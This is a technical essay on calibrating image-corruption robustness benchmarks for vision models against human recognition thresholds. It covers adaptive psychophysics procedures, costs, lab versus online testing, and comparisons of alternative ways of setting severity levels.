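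| Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | 0.2 seconds, then a mask | 3° | 16 |
| Rajalingham and colleagues | 0.1 seconds | about 6–8° | 2 |
| Mayo and colleagues | 0.017 to 10 seconds, then a mask | 8° | 50 |

Geirhos and colleagues chose short viewing times to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass. A corruption level calibrated this way reflects what people see at a glance. With unlimited time, the same people would tolerate more corruption, and a benchmark for medical images or satellite photographs should probably allow that time.

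Picture size matters because noise and blur each have a spatial scale. Noise that is independent between pixels becomes finer as the picture gets smaller or the viewer moves back, and the eye averages more of it away. Randomly mixing corruption levels within a block of trials can also affect the result. Geirhos and colleagues suggest in their 2017 paper that their observers might have done better if each block had contained only one noise level.

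The choice of answer categories affects the threshold even when the number of categories stays the same. Jang and colleagues and the Tübingen group both used sixteen categories, so chance accuracy was the same. But Jang and colleagues' list includes a hamster, a hare, a lion and a bison, which are easier to confuse in noise than a clock, a knife and a bicycle from the Tübingen list. In the 2017 experiments, observers identified only 77.5% of the cats in uncorrupted colour photographs and called 11.7% of them dogs. If the experimenters had replaced "dog" with a household object, accuracy on cats would probably have been higher at every corruption strength.

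## Calibrating a whole benchmark: a worked protocol and its cost

A designer has to fix the task and the viewing conditions before measuring anything. Suppose twenty observers sort colour photographs into sixteen categories, with each photograph shown for 2.5 seconds and 2 seconds allowed for an answer. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) used this timing in *LAION-C* to test people on a newer corruption benchmark. Each corruption will have three levels, set where accuracy is 5 percentage points below clean accuracy, 75% and 50%. At each level, all photographs will get the same strength of that corruption.

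The illustration uses Gaussian noise. Its numbers come from the invented observer in the worked example of constant stimuli, and thresholds vary by 20% from person to person.

### Preparing the noise and the photographs

The noise software accepts any standard deviation, so a finer scale can replace ImageNet-C's five strengths. The scale includes the clean photograph and 38 noise strengths from 0.03 to about 1.02, each 10% higher than the last.

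Equal steps in the raw parameter can leave a gap at the mild end. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, by Shen, Hu and colleagues, sampled each corruption's parameter evenly and then measured how much the images had changed. For shot noise, the samples covered only 59% of the scale of visual change and missed the small changes, because the noise grows quickly with the parameter. The paper suggests choosing evenly spaced amounts of visual change and then finding the parameter values that produce them, which takes more computing but no human trials.

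People should be able to name every photograph when it is clean. The designer could show 5,000 candidates to five people each and keep those that at least four of them name correctly. A photograph that 97% of people recognise passes this screen 99% of the time, and one that half of people recognise passes 19% of the time. Li and colleagues also removed photographs by hand if they contained an object from a second category, because the correct label would be ambiguous even to someone who saw the photograph clearly.

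Suppose 4,000 photographs pass the screening. LAION-C uses 4,368, each under six distortions at five intensities, which its designers considered enough to make a 3% difference between two models statistically significant. The finished benchmark must use photographs that passed the same screening, because unscreened ones would be harder on average and the corruption levels would no longer match the stated human thresholds.

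The designer sets 1,000 photographs aside for a final check and divides the other 3,000 into 20 sets of 150. Observer 1 sees set 1 with noise, set 2 with defocus blur, set 3 with fog, and so on. Observer 2 sees set 2 with noise, set 3 with defocus blur, and so on, returning to set 1 after set 20. Nobody sees a photograph twice, and across observers every photograph appears exactly once under each corruption, so no corruption is tested on easier photographs than another. The people who screened the photographs can't serve as observers because they have already seen them.

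### Collecting the answers and fitting the curves

Five people first complete a 20-trial staircase for each corruption. These staircases serve only to centre the prior for the main run, so an estimate within a factor of two is enough.

In the main run, each observer names 150 photographs per corruption. Fifteen are clean, and the other 135 come from three interleaved QUEST runs of 45 trials each, aimed at 90%, 70% and 40% correct. For the invented observer, these targets lie at noise strengths of about 0.12, 0.24 and 0.40. Spreading the trials across three targets lets the final fit estimate the slope instead of assuming it. Runs of this length are common in vision research. *Examining the relationship between ssVEP and psychophysical measures of contrast sensitivity* used 60 QUEST trials for most of its tests, and *Processing of translational, radial and rotational optic flow in older adults*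 stopped at 64.

*jsQUEST*, which runs QUEST in a web browser, has a default guess rate of 0.5 and a default steepness of 3.5, but sixteen-way naming of noisy photographs needs a guess rate of 1/16 and a steepness of about 2. Higher intensity must also make the task easier, so the designer has to enter the negative logarithm of the noise strength as the intensity. This flips the Weibull curve and slightly changes its shape. The change in shape should do little harm, because QUEST is used here only to choose the pictures and the final fit can use the proper curve.

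That fit is a hierarchical model of all 20 observers. A clean photograph is the same whichever corruption it accompanies, so the model can share one ceiling per observer across all 15 corruptions. With 225 clean photographs, the ceiling is uncertain by about 1 percentage point, compared with 4 points if each corruption had to rely on its own 15. Inverting the fitted curves then gives the levels:

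| Level | 5-point drop | 75% correct | 50% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise strength | 0.097 | 0.215 | 0.346 |
| Standard error, one observer | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| Standard error, mean of 20 observers | 8% | 5% | 5% |

These errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood and assume that every trial lands exactly on its target, so the real errors would be somewhat larger. The mild level is again the least certain. To be cautious, the designer could use the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.083, where the typical observer loses 3.7 points.

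Pain researchers already use a similar sequence. *A novel computational approach to pain perception modelling within a Bayesian framework* found a rough threshold for electrical stimuli and used it to start two QUEST series of 40 trials. It then fitted a curve for each person and read off the intensities that the person would detect 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. However, it fixed the curve's steepness at 3.5 for everyone. On QUEST's usual logarithmic scale, this makes each person's 75% intensity about 1.6 times their 25% intensity, regardless of their responses. A benchmark that copied this step would measure only one level and calculate the others from the assumed steepness.

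The last stage checks the levels on new people and new photographs. Ten new observers each name 20 of the reserved photographs at each level of each corruption. At the 75% level for noise, their average accuracy should be about 74%, because averaging over people with different thresholds lowers it slightly. Uncertainty in the level and the small sample give the check a standard error of about 4 points, so any result from 65% to 83% would be no cause for concern. The check can therefore catch a programming mistake or a badly wrong curve, but not a small bias. The designer should publish the measured accuracy next to the intended one. Adjusting the levels to match the check would turn the new observers' answers into more calibration data and leave no independent data for testing the levels.

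### Corruptions that need special treatment

Snow and glass blur each have several parameters. Glass blur needs a blur width, a distance over which pixels swap places and a number of passes. The designer has to choose a single path through these settings along which the picture gets steadily worse. In LAION-C's "Glitched" distortion, for example, the number of displaced regions rises from 4 to 20 between the mildest and harshest levels, while their sideways shift rises from 8% to 200% of the picture's width and the colour offset from 4 to 20 pixels.

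Software can interpolate between existing severity levels. *RDumb* (2023), a study of models that adapt during testing, changes ImageNet-C severity in steps of 0.25 instead of 1. Parameters that take only whole numbers will still change in uneven steps, but this doesn't bias QUEST.

An image metric can show whether image quality falls along the path. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* required its corruptions to pass this check before testing any model, and made each one reproducible from a random seed. Seeding would also help with snow, frost and fog, whose random patterns might otherwise differ between the images people saw and those in the benchmark.

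QUEST+ could vary the parameters separately, and *QuestPlus* (2018), a MATLAB version, supports this. This would probably produce many combinations at which people are correct 75% of the time, and the designer would still have to pick one. Choosing the path first takes far fewer trials.

Brightness poses a different problem, because people's accuracy may never fall to chance. ImageNet-C's software brightens a picture by raising only the value channel in hue, saturation and value, so differences in hue and saturation remain even when every pixel is as bright as possible. Suppose observers still name 70% of the photographs correctly at the maximum strength. Then there is no 50% threshold, and the QUEST run that targets 40% spends its 45 trials at or near the maximum. The designer should therefore include the maximum strength in the pilot and estimate the curve's floor from the data instead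 of fixing it at the guess rate of 1/16. If accuracy never falls to a target level for some corruption, the benchmark should omit that level for that corruption and average each level only over the corruptions that have it.

Stronger corruption may also not make a picture harder to recognize, since brightening can reveal an object in a dark one. This matters for the calibration only if accuracy over the whole collection goes up somewhere along the scale. A half-hour test in which five people each name ten photographs at eight strengths would reveal any large rise. If accuracy rises at first and then falls, the designer can start the scale at the peak. If it rises and falls repeatedly, the designer needs another measure of strength, such as an image metric. Shen and colleagues use visual information fidelity, which suits changes to pixel values but not geometric ones, so it would not help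 with ImageNet-C's elastic stretching.

### What the trials cost

At 4.5 seconds a trial, an observer completes 800 trials an hour. The next table uses LAION-C's base pay of €12 an hour.

| Design | Trials | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stimuli: 15 corruptions, 8 strengths, 60 trials, 20 observers | 144,000 | 180 | €2,160 |
| Adaptive: 15 corruptions, 150 trials, 20 observers | 45,000 | 56 | €675 |
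| A threshold for every image: 50,000 images, 15 corruptions, 40 trials | 30,000,000 | 37,500 | €450,000 |

The constant-stimuli design takes each observer nine hours, and the adaptive design takes less than three. The main reason is that the constant-stimuli design measures each observer more precisely than the group average requires. Its 480 trials per observer and corruption would reduce the standard error of the mean 50% threshold only from 4.9% to 4.6%. The adaptive rule accounts for only part of the saving. With well-placed strengths, 150 constant-stimuli trials would locate one observer's 50% threshold about as precisely as the adaptive run, and the 75% threshold to within about 15%, compared with 12% for the adaptive run. The adaptive rule mainly protects against a badly guessed range of strengths.

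Almost no research group could measure a threshold for every image. If nobody may see the same photograph twice, each photograph needs 600 different people, 40 for each corruption. If only 600 people took part, each would have to work for more than 60 hours.

The main run is also less than half of the bill for a complete calibration:

| Stage | Trials | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening 5,000 photographs, five people each | 25,000 | 31 | €375 |
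| Range-finding staircases, five people | 1,500 | 2 | €23 |
| Main adaptive run, 20 observers | 45,000 | 56 | €675 |
| Check on ten new observers | 9,000 | 11 | €135 |
| Warm-up and breaks, 15 minutes in each of 115 sessions | – | 29 | €345 |
| Total | 80,500 | 129 | €1,553 |

The real total would be higher. LAION-C relied on bonuses to lift its pay above the local minimum wage, and it lost one of its 20 participants to extreme tiredness. Staff time is likely to cost more than the participants do. A research assistant who costs €25 an hour and supervises every session individually would add about €3,200. Li and colleagues also used an existing psychophysics laboratory with a darkened cabin, a chin rest and a specialised monitor. A group without one would have to buy or borrow the equipment. Ethics review, which online studies also need, costs little but can delay the start by weeks or months.

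Shorter viewing times would make calibration faster. Shen and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds. Their full experiment for one corruption, in which five people judged each of 2,000 images, took about 5.55 hours, or 2 seconds per answer. But the thresholds would then describe recognition at a glance, so the choice of viewing time should depend on what the benchmark is for.

### Laboratory or online

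Online testing needs no supervisor or testing cabin, but the designer cannot control the screen, lighting or viewing distance. Studies that measured thresholds both online and in the lab have had mixed results.

Leadbeater, McGraw and Ledgeway (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Assessing the reliability of web-based measurements of visual function*. They tested the same 18 people at home and in the laboratory. Participants saw two striped patches, either one after the other or side by side, and picked the one with a given orientation. At home, they used a piece of string to keep their eyes 60 centimetres from the screen and typed in the screen's width so that the software could scale the patches.

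Laboratory thresholds were on average 5% higher than home thresholds in the one-after-the-other task and no different in the side-by-side task. Individuals varied more, with the typical person's two thresholds differing by 23% in one task and 16% in the other. In the less consistent task, most people's laboratory thresholds would be expected to fall between about 0.63 and 1.76 times their home thresholds. Some of this scatter would probably also appear between two laboratory sessions, but Leadbeater and colleagues did not measure that. The small average differences are encouraging for setting a benchmark level, which depends on the group average.

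However, the task was a favourable one, because the patches had fairly high contrast and a screen that is too dim or too bright hardly changes the angle of a stripe. In *Crowdsourcing visual perception experiments*, Sasaki and Yamada (2019) used a harder test, measuring the lowest contrast at which people can tell which way a striped patch tilts. They tested 24 people in a laboratory and 166 online, with 560 trials each. Average thresholds were statistically equivalent between the two groups for three of the four stripe widths and marginally so for the finest.

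Two things weaken this result. Sasaki and Yamada had to discard 84 of the 166 online participants, mostly because their accuracy fell as contrast rose or their fitted threshold was impossible. Only 10 had failed an attention check. The agreement was therefore shown only for the half of the sample whose data made sense. Low pay may partly explain the losses, since the online participants received 50 yen for all 560 trials. The equivalence test was also lenient, allowing a difference of up to half a standard deviation. If thresholds vary by 20% between people, that is a shift of 10%, twice the standard error of the noise levels calculated above.

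A further 285 people saw each stimulus only once, and their thresholds were much higher, by roughly 10 to 16 percentage points of contrast for the middle two stripe widths. Sasaki and Yamada suspect noisy data, but the analysis probably contributed too. They fitted one curve to everyone's pooled answers, which flattens the curve, and they could not exclude people who had responded haphazardly. A flatter curve gives a higher threshold at their criterion of 82% correct, because that criterion is above the midpoint for a two-choice task. Pooling careful and haphazard respondents in a naming task would likewise make a benchmark's mild corruption levels too weak.

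Other comparisons found no significant difference, but this is limited evidence that thresholds match across settings. In *The functional relevance of visuospatial processing speed across the lifespan*, the median threshold was 430 milliseconds for 86 young adults in the laboratory and 372 for 2,170 online. This 13% gap was not statistically significant, but it would matter for a severity level. *A novel, rapid, quantitative method for face discrimination* also found no significant difference between calibrated and home screens, but the comparison was too small to rule out a large one.

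Stark, Turton and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the validation of crowdsourced experiments for lightness perception*, argue that errors from home screens average out, and calculate how many online participants are needed to match the statistical power of a laboratory study. Averaging works if some screens are too bright and others too dim, but it doesn't remove an error that most home screens share. For example, slow displays probably kept the briefest pictures visible too long in the experiments by Mayo and colleagues. Variation between screens also flattens a pooled curve, just as variation between people does.

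Some of the missing control can be recovered. *Controlling for Participants' Viewing Distance in Large-Scale, Psychophysical Online Experiments* introduced a "virtual chinrest", which has participants match a shape on the screen to a credit card, then estimates their viewing distance from the position of their blind spot. Software for adaptive testing is no longer an obstacle either. In *PyBOLE*, Myrodia, Buisine and colleagues (2026) ran QUEST+ online and got results consistent with a laboratory version of the same experiment.

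Online testing is cheaper than laboratory testing, even when much of the data has to be discarded. *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* kept only 272 of 400 paid participants, partly because its design could not adjust the contrast for each person, as an adaptive procedure does. If a third to a half of the data is lost, participant pay for the main run rises from €675 to roughly €1,000–1,400. The same run in a laboratory costs about €2,100 with a supervisor paid €25 an hour.

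The difference of €700 to €1,100 is small for a benchmark that others may use for years, so the main run should take place in a laboratory if the designer has access to one. This matters most for fog, contrast and brightness, which depend on how the screen displays light and dark. Screening clean photographs is less sensitive to testing conditions and could be done online. A designer who has to run everything online should also test some of the same people in a laboratory, as Leadbeater and colleagues advise.

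### Where the designer can save

Similar corruptions can share human data. Shen and colleagues found that several kinds of noise affect people similarly, as do several kinds of blur. Under their grouping, one measurement covers ImageNet-C's three kinds of noise and another covers its defocus and glass blur. This reduces the corruptions to measure from 15 to 12, saving 9,000 trials and €135. The shared thresholds are amounts of visual change, so they have to be converted into parameter values for each corruption using an image metric.

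Shen and colleagues also propose a test for finding such groups, which takes about five minutes. People see corrupted pictures and say whether the same corruption produced them. But not all noise is interchangeable. Jang and colleagues found that cloudy noise was harder than pixel noise for nearly everyone. For fifteen corruptions, saving €135 hardly justifies the added assumption. Sharing would make more sense for a benchmark with dozens of variants.

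A vision model can replace the range-finding staircases, but these cost only €23. The model is more useful for finding corruptions that sometimes get easier as their strength increases, because it can classify thousands of photographs at every strength before anyone recruits an observer. The prior for the main run should stay broad, since the model's thresholds may be far from human ones. In LAION-C, the best model clearly beat the best person on three of the six distortions.

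Stopping at a stated precision can save trials, but a rule applied to single observers should be loose to avoid wasting them. If each observer's 50% threshold were uncertain by 20% instead of 9%, the standard error for the group of 20 would rise only from 4.9% to 6.3%. The program's estimates of its own precision also tend to be too high, so a minimum number of trials is a sensible safeguard.

A better approach is to set a precision target for the level itself and keep recruiting until the hierarchical model's estimate meets it. Estimating the 50% level for noise to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 19 observers. Halving that margin takes about 74 and raises the pay for the main run from roughly €640 to €2,500.

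## Human-calibrated levels compared with hand-picked, metric-matched and model-matched levels

Measuring human thresholds is worth the expense only if cheaper ways of setting levels fall short. A designer can pick the strengths by hand, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for ImageNet-C, or match corruptions on an image metric, so that level 3 of every corruption has the same structural similarity to the clean image. The designer can also match them on a reference model, so that the model is equally accurate at level 3 of every corruption. Benchmarks have used all three methods, and LAION-C tuned its levels partly on people.

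### What hand-picked levels leave out

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* measured how much of the possible range of damage ImageNet-C covers, on the 0-to-1 scale of visual change that Hu and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues divided this scale into 40 intervals and counted an interval as covered if it contained at least 20 test images. They did the same for their own test set, for which they drew each corruption's parameter at random.

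| Corruption | Covered by ImageNet-C | Covered by random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C has 250,000 images per corruption and the new set has 50,000, so the gaps in ImageNet-C come from where its levels lie, not from too few images. For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5. By this metric, even its mildest noise usually destroys about half of the picture's information.

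The gaps affect how models rank. Shen and colleagues score a model by the area under its smoothed accuracy curve,

R = ∫ s(v) dv, from v = 0 to v = 1

where s(v) is the accuracy at visual change v. Every amount of change then counts equally, however many test images have it. On Gaussian noise, two versions of a network called NoisyMix have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the newer one has the larger area. SIN and SIN_IN_IN, two ResNet-50 networks trained with altered textures, swap places: SIN does better on ImageNet-C and worse over the full range.

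This doesn't prove that ImageNet-C's ranking is wrong, because SIN may be the better network under heavy noise, which is mostly what ImageNet-C tests. But nothing in the benchmark's design justifies giving heavy noise so much weight.

Spacing levels evenly by visual change, an image metric, has its own drawback, because the levels are then uneven in human difficulty. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers to corrupted pictures and 50,000 to clean ones from 7,718 people, using 14 corruptions and 16 categories. People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then quickly after a turning point, which for uniform noise was at a visual change of about 0.8. Four fifths of the score for that noise therefore comes from pictures that people find fairly easy, and the levels at which people are 75% and 50% correct would probably both lie in the last fifth.

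With human thresholds, a designer could cut off each corruption at the level where people start to fail. This would protect the labels more precisely than dropping level 5 from every corruption. In the car experiment by Hu and colleagues, for example, ImageNet-C's brightness went beyond human limits, but its noise did not.

### Scoring a model against the human curve

With a human curve on the same axis, a benchmark can show where a model falls behind people and where it overtakes them. Shen and colleagues define two scores for this. Let A_h and A_m be the areas under the human and model curves. Let B_h be the area between the curves wherever people are ahead, and B_m the area between them wherever the model is ahead. Then

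human-relative robustness = 1 − B_h / A_h

superiority = B_m / A_m

Suppose people are 95% correct up to a visual change of 0.8, after which their accuracy falls in a straight line to 5% at 1. A model is 85% correct up to 0.9, then also falls in a straight line to 5% at 1. The areas are A_h = 0.86 and A_m = 0.81, and the gaps are B_h = 0.081 and B_m = 0.031. The model's human-relative robustness is 0.91 and its superiority is 0.04. These two scores show that the model is behind people on most pictures and ahead on the most heavily changed ones, whereas a single average would show only that it is 5 points behind.

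Real networks showed a similar pattern. Shen and colleagues tested 21, and none reached a human-relative robustness of 1 for accuracy on Gaussian noise, but the best three were more accurate than people at visual changes above 0.85. The largest remaining gaps were for blur. These networks date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap sizes are probably out of date.

The scores depend on the measure of corruption used for the axis, though not on discrete severity levels. If the designer measured noise by its standard deviation, the same two curves would enclose a different area. Each person gave only about 16 answers, so the human curves are pooled across people, which makes them shallower than a typical person's curve.

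### Levels matched on an image metric

Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) set corruption levels by structural similarity (SSIM) in *RobustSpring*, a benchmark for programs that estimate motion and depth from stereo video. Each of its 20 corruptions has only one level, because running a single model on all 20 can produce 2.1 terabytes of data. They adjusted each corruption until its SSIM was about 0.7, or about 0.2 for the four kinds of noise. Noise lowers SSIM more than blur does, so with a shared target the noise would have looked too weak.

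Their settings suggest that ImageNet-C's numbering is uneven across corruption types. Their Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.115, just below ImageNet-C's level 2. Their defocus blur has a radius of 6 pixels, which is level 3, and their brightness shift of 0.39 is just below level 4. The blur comparison is loose because 6 pixels is a smaller part of a high-resolution video frame than of an ImageNet photograph.

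Oei and colleagues checked these targets with a small user study of 14 sessions, each with ten comparisons. In each comparison, people saw a clean frame and three corrupted versions, with SSIMs of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2. They picked the version that looked most "reasonably" corrupted, meaning clearly damaged but still close to the original. They chose the benchmark's target 87% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

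The result supports 0.7 over two very different alternatives, but it doesn't distinguish 0.7 from 0.6 or 0.8. For noise, the target is the harshest of the three options. If each of the five corruptions had 28 of the 140 comparisons, the overall figure would be possible even with agreement in only 10 of the 28 noise comparisons, which is close to chance. Participants judged appearance, so the study doesn't show that the corruptions are equally hard for people or for models.

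The benchmark's score relies on the levels being equal. Oei and colleagues start from a ratio in which f is the model's output, I the clean image and I′ the corrupted one:

L = ‖f(I) − f(I′)‖ / ‖I − I′‖

They then drop the denominator, on the grounds that matching the SSIM has made the corruptions about equally large. But the denominator measures changes in pixel values, which still differ greatly between corruptions. Before clipping, the brightness shift changes every pixel by 0.39, while Gaussian noise typically changes a pixel by 0.115. Restoring the denominator would change how the two corruptions compare by a factor of about three.

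### Why equal metric values are not equal difficulty

Zhang and colleagues calibrated their six new corruptions on two metrics, with level 5 targets of about 12 to 14 decibels for peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and 0.30 to 0.40 for SSIM. All six had a PSNR between 11.4 and 12.8 decibels, but SSIM ranged from 0.14 for salt-and-pepper noise to 0.67 for patch masking, which covers part of the picture with a solid block. Each corruption has one parameter, so a designer can usually hit one target but not both.

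Model accuracy at level 5 varied even more. Patch masking has a PSNR of 11.8 and Gaussian noise, taken from ImageNet-C, has 13.4, so the masking is slightly worse by this metric. Yet the three classifiers were right on 47% to 54% of the masked images and only 5% to 9% of the noisy ones. A block covering 30% of the picture often leaves enough of the object visible to recognize it, while noise affects every part of the object. SSIM ranks this pair correctly but fails on others, such as the JPEG and noise levels compared in the discussion of ImageNet-C.

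The order of difficulty also depends on the images. On bird photographs, patch masking was no longer the mildest corruption for any of the three classifiers. Fog was the mildest for one, and a regular grid of missing pixels was the mildest for the other two.

Even the metric values are hard to reproduce. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* measured ImageNet-C's corruptions on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and Zhang and colleagues measured four of them on ImageNet photographs. The last column uses LPIPS, which compares how a neural network represents the original and corrupted images and, unlike PSNR and SSIM, rises with damage.

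| Corruption at level 3 | PSNR, Zhang and colleagues | PSNR, taxonomy | SSIM, Zhang and colleagues | SSIM, taxonomy | LPIPS, taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 18.4 | 15.8 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Motion blur | 19.9 | 20.2 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Fog | 12.7 | 12.3 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| JPEG compression | 27.4 | 26.7 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

The PSNR values roughly agree, but the SSIM values do not. Noise is the most damaging of the four corruptions in one SSIM column and the second mildest in the other. Different photographs can hardly explain such a large gap, so the two groups probably computed SSIM differently. A designer who matched corruptions on SSIM would get much weaker noise with one SSIM implementation than with the other. Anyone who publishes metric-matched levels should therefore also publish the metric's code.

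Metrics are still good for finding mistakes in a hand-picked series. For example, ImageNet-C's elastic stretching has an LPIPS of 0.42 at level 1, 0.51 at level 2 and 0.21 at level 3, and level 3 is also milder than level 1 on the other two metrics. Pixel-based metrics can overstate the damage when a corruption only moves image content around, but a drop on all three metrics is worth investigating. The taxonomy sets no levels, and it warns against using its measurements as a substitute for task difficulty.

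Shen and colleagues compared human curves for 14 corruptions and found two groups within which the curves did not differ significantly. One group contains Gaussian, shot, impulse and uniform noise, and the other contains Gaussian, median, glass, defocus and plain blur. The remaining corruptions, including motion blur, behaved differently, so the same value of visual change does not always mean the same difficulty. Researchers can therefore use a metric to transfer a human threshold from one kind of noise to a similar kind, but not from noise to frost.

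Models may perform differently on corruptions that are similarly hard for people. At a visual change above 0.8, networks did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people found the two about equally hard. A benchmark that shares human data across a group of such corruptions still needs to test models on each one.

### Levels matched on a reference model

Continuously Changing Corruptions, the benchmark introduced in *RDumb*, uses a ResNet-50 as its reference. It tests models that keep adapting to the images they receive, and changes in difficulty would make it hard to tell whether such a model is getting better or worse. Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions, one applied after the other. The calibration works as follows:

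1. Interpolate each corruption's parameters to 21 levels, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. For every ordered pair of corruptions and every combination of levels, corrupt the same 5,000 photographs and record the ResNet-50's accuracy.
3. Choose a target accuracy of 34%, 17% or 2%.
4. Start with one corruption at the level closest to the target. Then repeatedly weaken it by one step or strengthen the second corruption by one step, whichever keeps accuracy closer to the target.

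With 15 corruptions there are 210 ordered pairs, each with 441 combinations of levels, which makes 92,610 conditions and just over 463 million images. People would need about 579,000 hours to name them all at 4.5 seconds a trial, so no human experiment could map the combinations this thoroughly. The model's measured accuracy has a standard error of about half a percentage point at the 17% target.

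For the ResNet-50, the calibration worked almost perfectly: its average accuracy was 34.1%, 17.3% and 1.5% at the three targets. A vision transformer that did not adapt also stayed at a steady accuracy throughout, so matching on one network can keep difficulty roughly constant for another. But the level at which difficulty is constant varies widely between networks:

| Target for the ResNet-50 | ResNet-50's accuracy | Range over nine networks |
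|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17.3% | 12% to 48% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.8% to 24% |

Another network can still name nearly a quarter of the objects in images on which the ResNet-50 almost always fails. The benchmark's levels are therefore hard for one network, but not necessarily for others. If a ResNet-50 is unusually sensitive to noise, matching the levels to its performance will make the benchmark's noise unusually mild, and so easy for every other model.

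Reference models also become outdated. The *RDumb* paper notes that AlexNet, which ImageNet-C uses to scale its scores, has become less relevant, and the same will happen to the ResNet-50. A designer could recalibrate with a newer network, but that would change the levels, and old scores would no longer be comparable with new ones. The ResNet-50's accuracy also doesn't show whether people can still see the object.

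### Levels tuned partly on people

LAION-C comes closest of these benchmarks to human calibration. Li and colleagues designed six artificial distortions that are rare even in huge web-image training sets. They set the harshest level so that either people or the vision transformer ViT-B could only guess, and chose the milder levels so that accuracy would fall gradually from near perfect.

Nineteen observers then completed 600 trials each, for a total of 11,400. Each observer saw two of the distortions, so about six people saw each distortion. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels for the observers and for the best model in the paper's results table.

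| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 51% | 58% | 54% |
| Bent vertical lines | 44% | 55% | 58% |
| Glitched | 71% | 79% | 78% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53% | 63% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34% | 40% | 81% |
| Stickers on top | 29% | 36% | 53% |

The distortions differ widely in difficulty for people, whose average accuracy ranges from 29% to 71% across them. Aiming for a common endpoint did not equalize difficulty across the rest of the scale, particularly as the endpoint could come from either people or a model. Setting the middle levels at people's thresholds for 75% and 50% correct would have made those levels equally hard for people across all distortions.

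Nine of the 18 models in the table, all from 2025 or earlier, scored higher overall than the average person's 47%. Four also beat the "best human observer" at 55%. That figure combines the best person's score on each distortion, so no single observer achieved it. Only about six people were tested per distortion, and the figure would probably rise if more took part.

The harshest level didn't remain too difficult for long either. A vision transformer larger than the ViT-B correctly classified 57% of the harshest checkerboard images and 47% of the harshest glitched ones. LAION-C does separate models well. The standard deviation of accuracy across nine models was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks of unfamiliar images. But Li and colleagues changed both the distortions and how they set the levels, so we can't attribute the improvement to the levels alone.

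LAION-C also shows that labels become uncertain when corruption exceeds human limits. At the harshest level, the sticker corruption covers 92% of the object and the geometric-shape corruption covers 93%. Li and colleagues suspect that models succeed at this level partly by using the background. If a model outputs "boat" because a strip of water is visible, the output matches the label, but the model may not have recognised a boat.

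In other cases, the information about the object may survive in a form that people can't use. Fine-tuning on LAION-C's distortions raised the larger transformer's accuracy on the harshest vertical lines from 19% to 90%, so the labels were evidently recoverable from the pictures. But this test doesn't show whether the model recovered them from the object or its surroundings, so it is a weaker check on label quality than human recognition.

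Even at equal accuracy, people and models fail on different images. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. κ is 1 for identical patterns of errors and 0 if they agree no more than chance would predict. For people and models it was mostly below 0.45. Suppose a person and a model are each right half the time and κ is 0.3. They then agree on 65% of the images, and the model is right on 35% of those the person gets wrong. A human-calibrated level fixes how many images people recognise but not which ones.

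### The four methods side by side

| | Hand-picked | Metric-matched | Model-matched | Human-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal difficulty across corruptions | No | Only for similar corruptions | For the reference model | For people, in the task tested |
| Are the labels still fair? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | For a known share of images |
| As models improve | Levels may become too easy | Levels may become too easy | Reference also becomes outdated | Levels may become too easy, but the reference stays relevant |
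| Adding a new corruption | Another guess | Needs the same metric code | Needs the same model and images | Needs new observers |
| Cost of setting the levels | Almost nothing | A little computing | From a little computing to 463 million images | About €1,550 in participant pay for 15 corruptions, plus staff and equipment |

All four methods produce a list of parameter values that anyone can copy, so a human-calibrated benchmark is no harder to use than ImageNet-C, but it is harder to extend. Another laboratory can repeat a metric or model calibration exactly if it has the code, while a new group of 20 observers would typically give a threshold that differs by several per cent. This variation is small compared with the differences between corruptions in the other methods. A 5% error in the noise strength changes the invented observer's accuracy at the 50% level by about 3 percentage points,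 whereas the nine networks at one level of Continuously Changing Corruptions differ by 36.

The clearest advantage of human calibration is label quality. The other methods can produce excellent levels for comparing models with each other, but none of them measures when people stop seeing the object. I would therefore treat a human measurement as essential for a benchmark meant to compare machine vision with human vision.

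### When another method is the better choice

Levels tied to human performance may be too easy for ranking the strongest models. A vision transformer that averages 99% on LAION-C's checkerboard has almost no room to improve, even though people average 53%. Saturation at a human threshold first shows that models have caught up with people, but after that the level no longer separates the models. A designer can add harsher levels to rank them and score those levels separately, since the labels there no longer have human support.

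Training on a benchmark's corruptions can raise a model's score no matter how the levels were set. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a standard ResNet-50 on about 12,000 of their own images, and its human-relative robustness to glass blur rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Hendrycks and Dietterich's rule against training on the test corruptions would be just as necessary with human-calibrated levels.

Engineers may care more about physical conditions than about human performance. RobustSpring's fog, for example, uses a standard model in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

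exp(−D · ln 20 / V)

where D is the object's distance and V is the visibility range. At a distance of V, 5% of the light gets through. Someone who has to approve a car camera for 50-metre visibility needs a test at V = 50 metres, wherever people's 75% threshold happens to lie.

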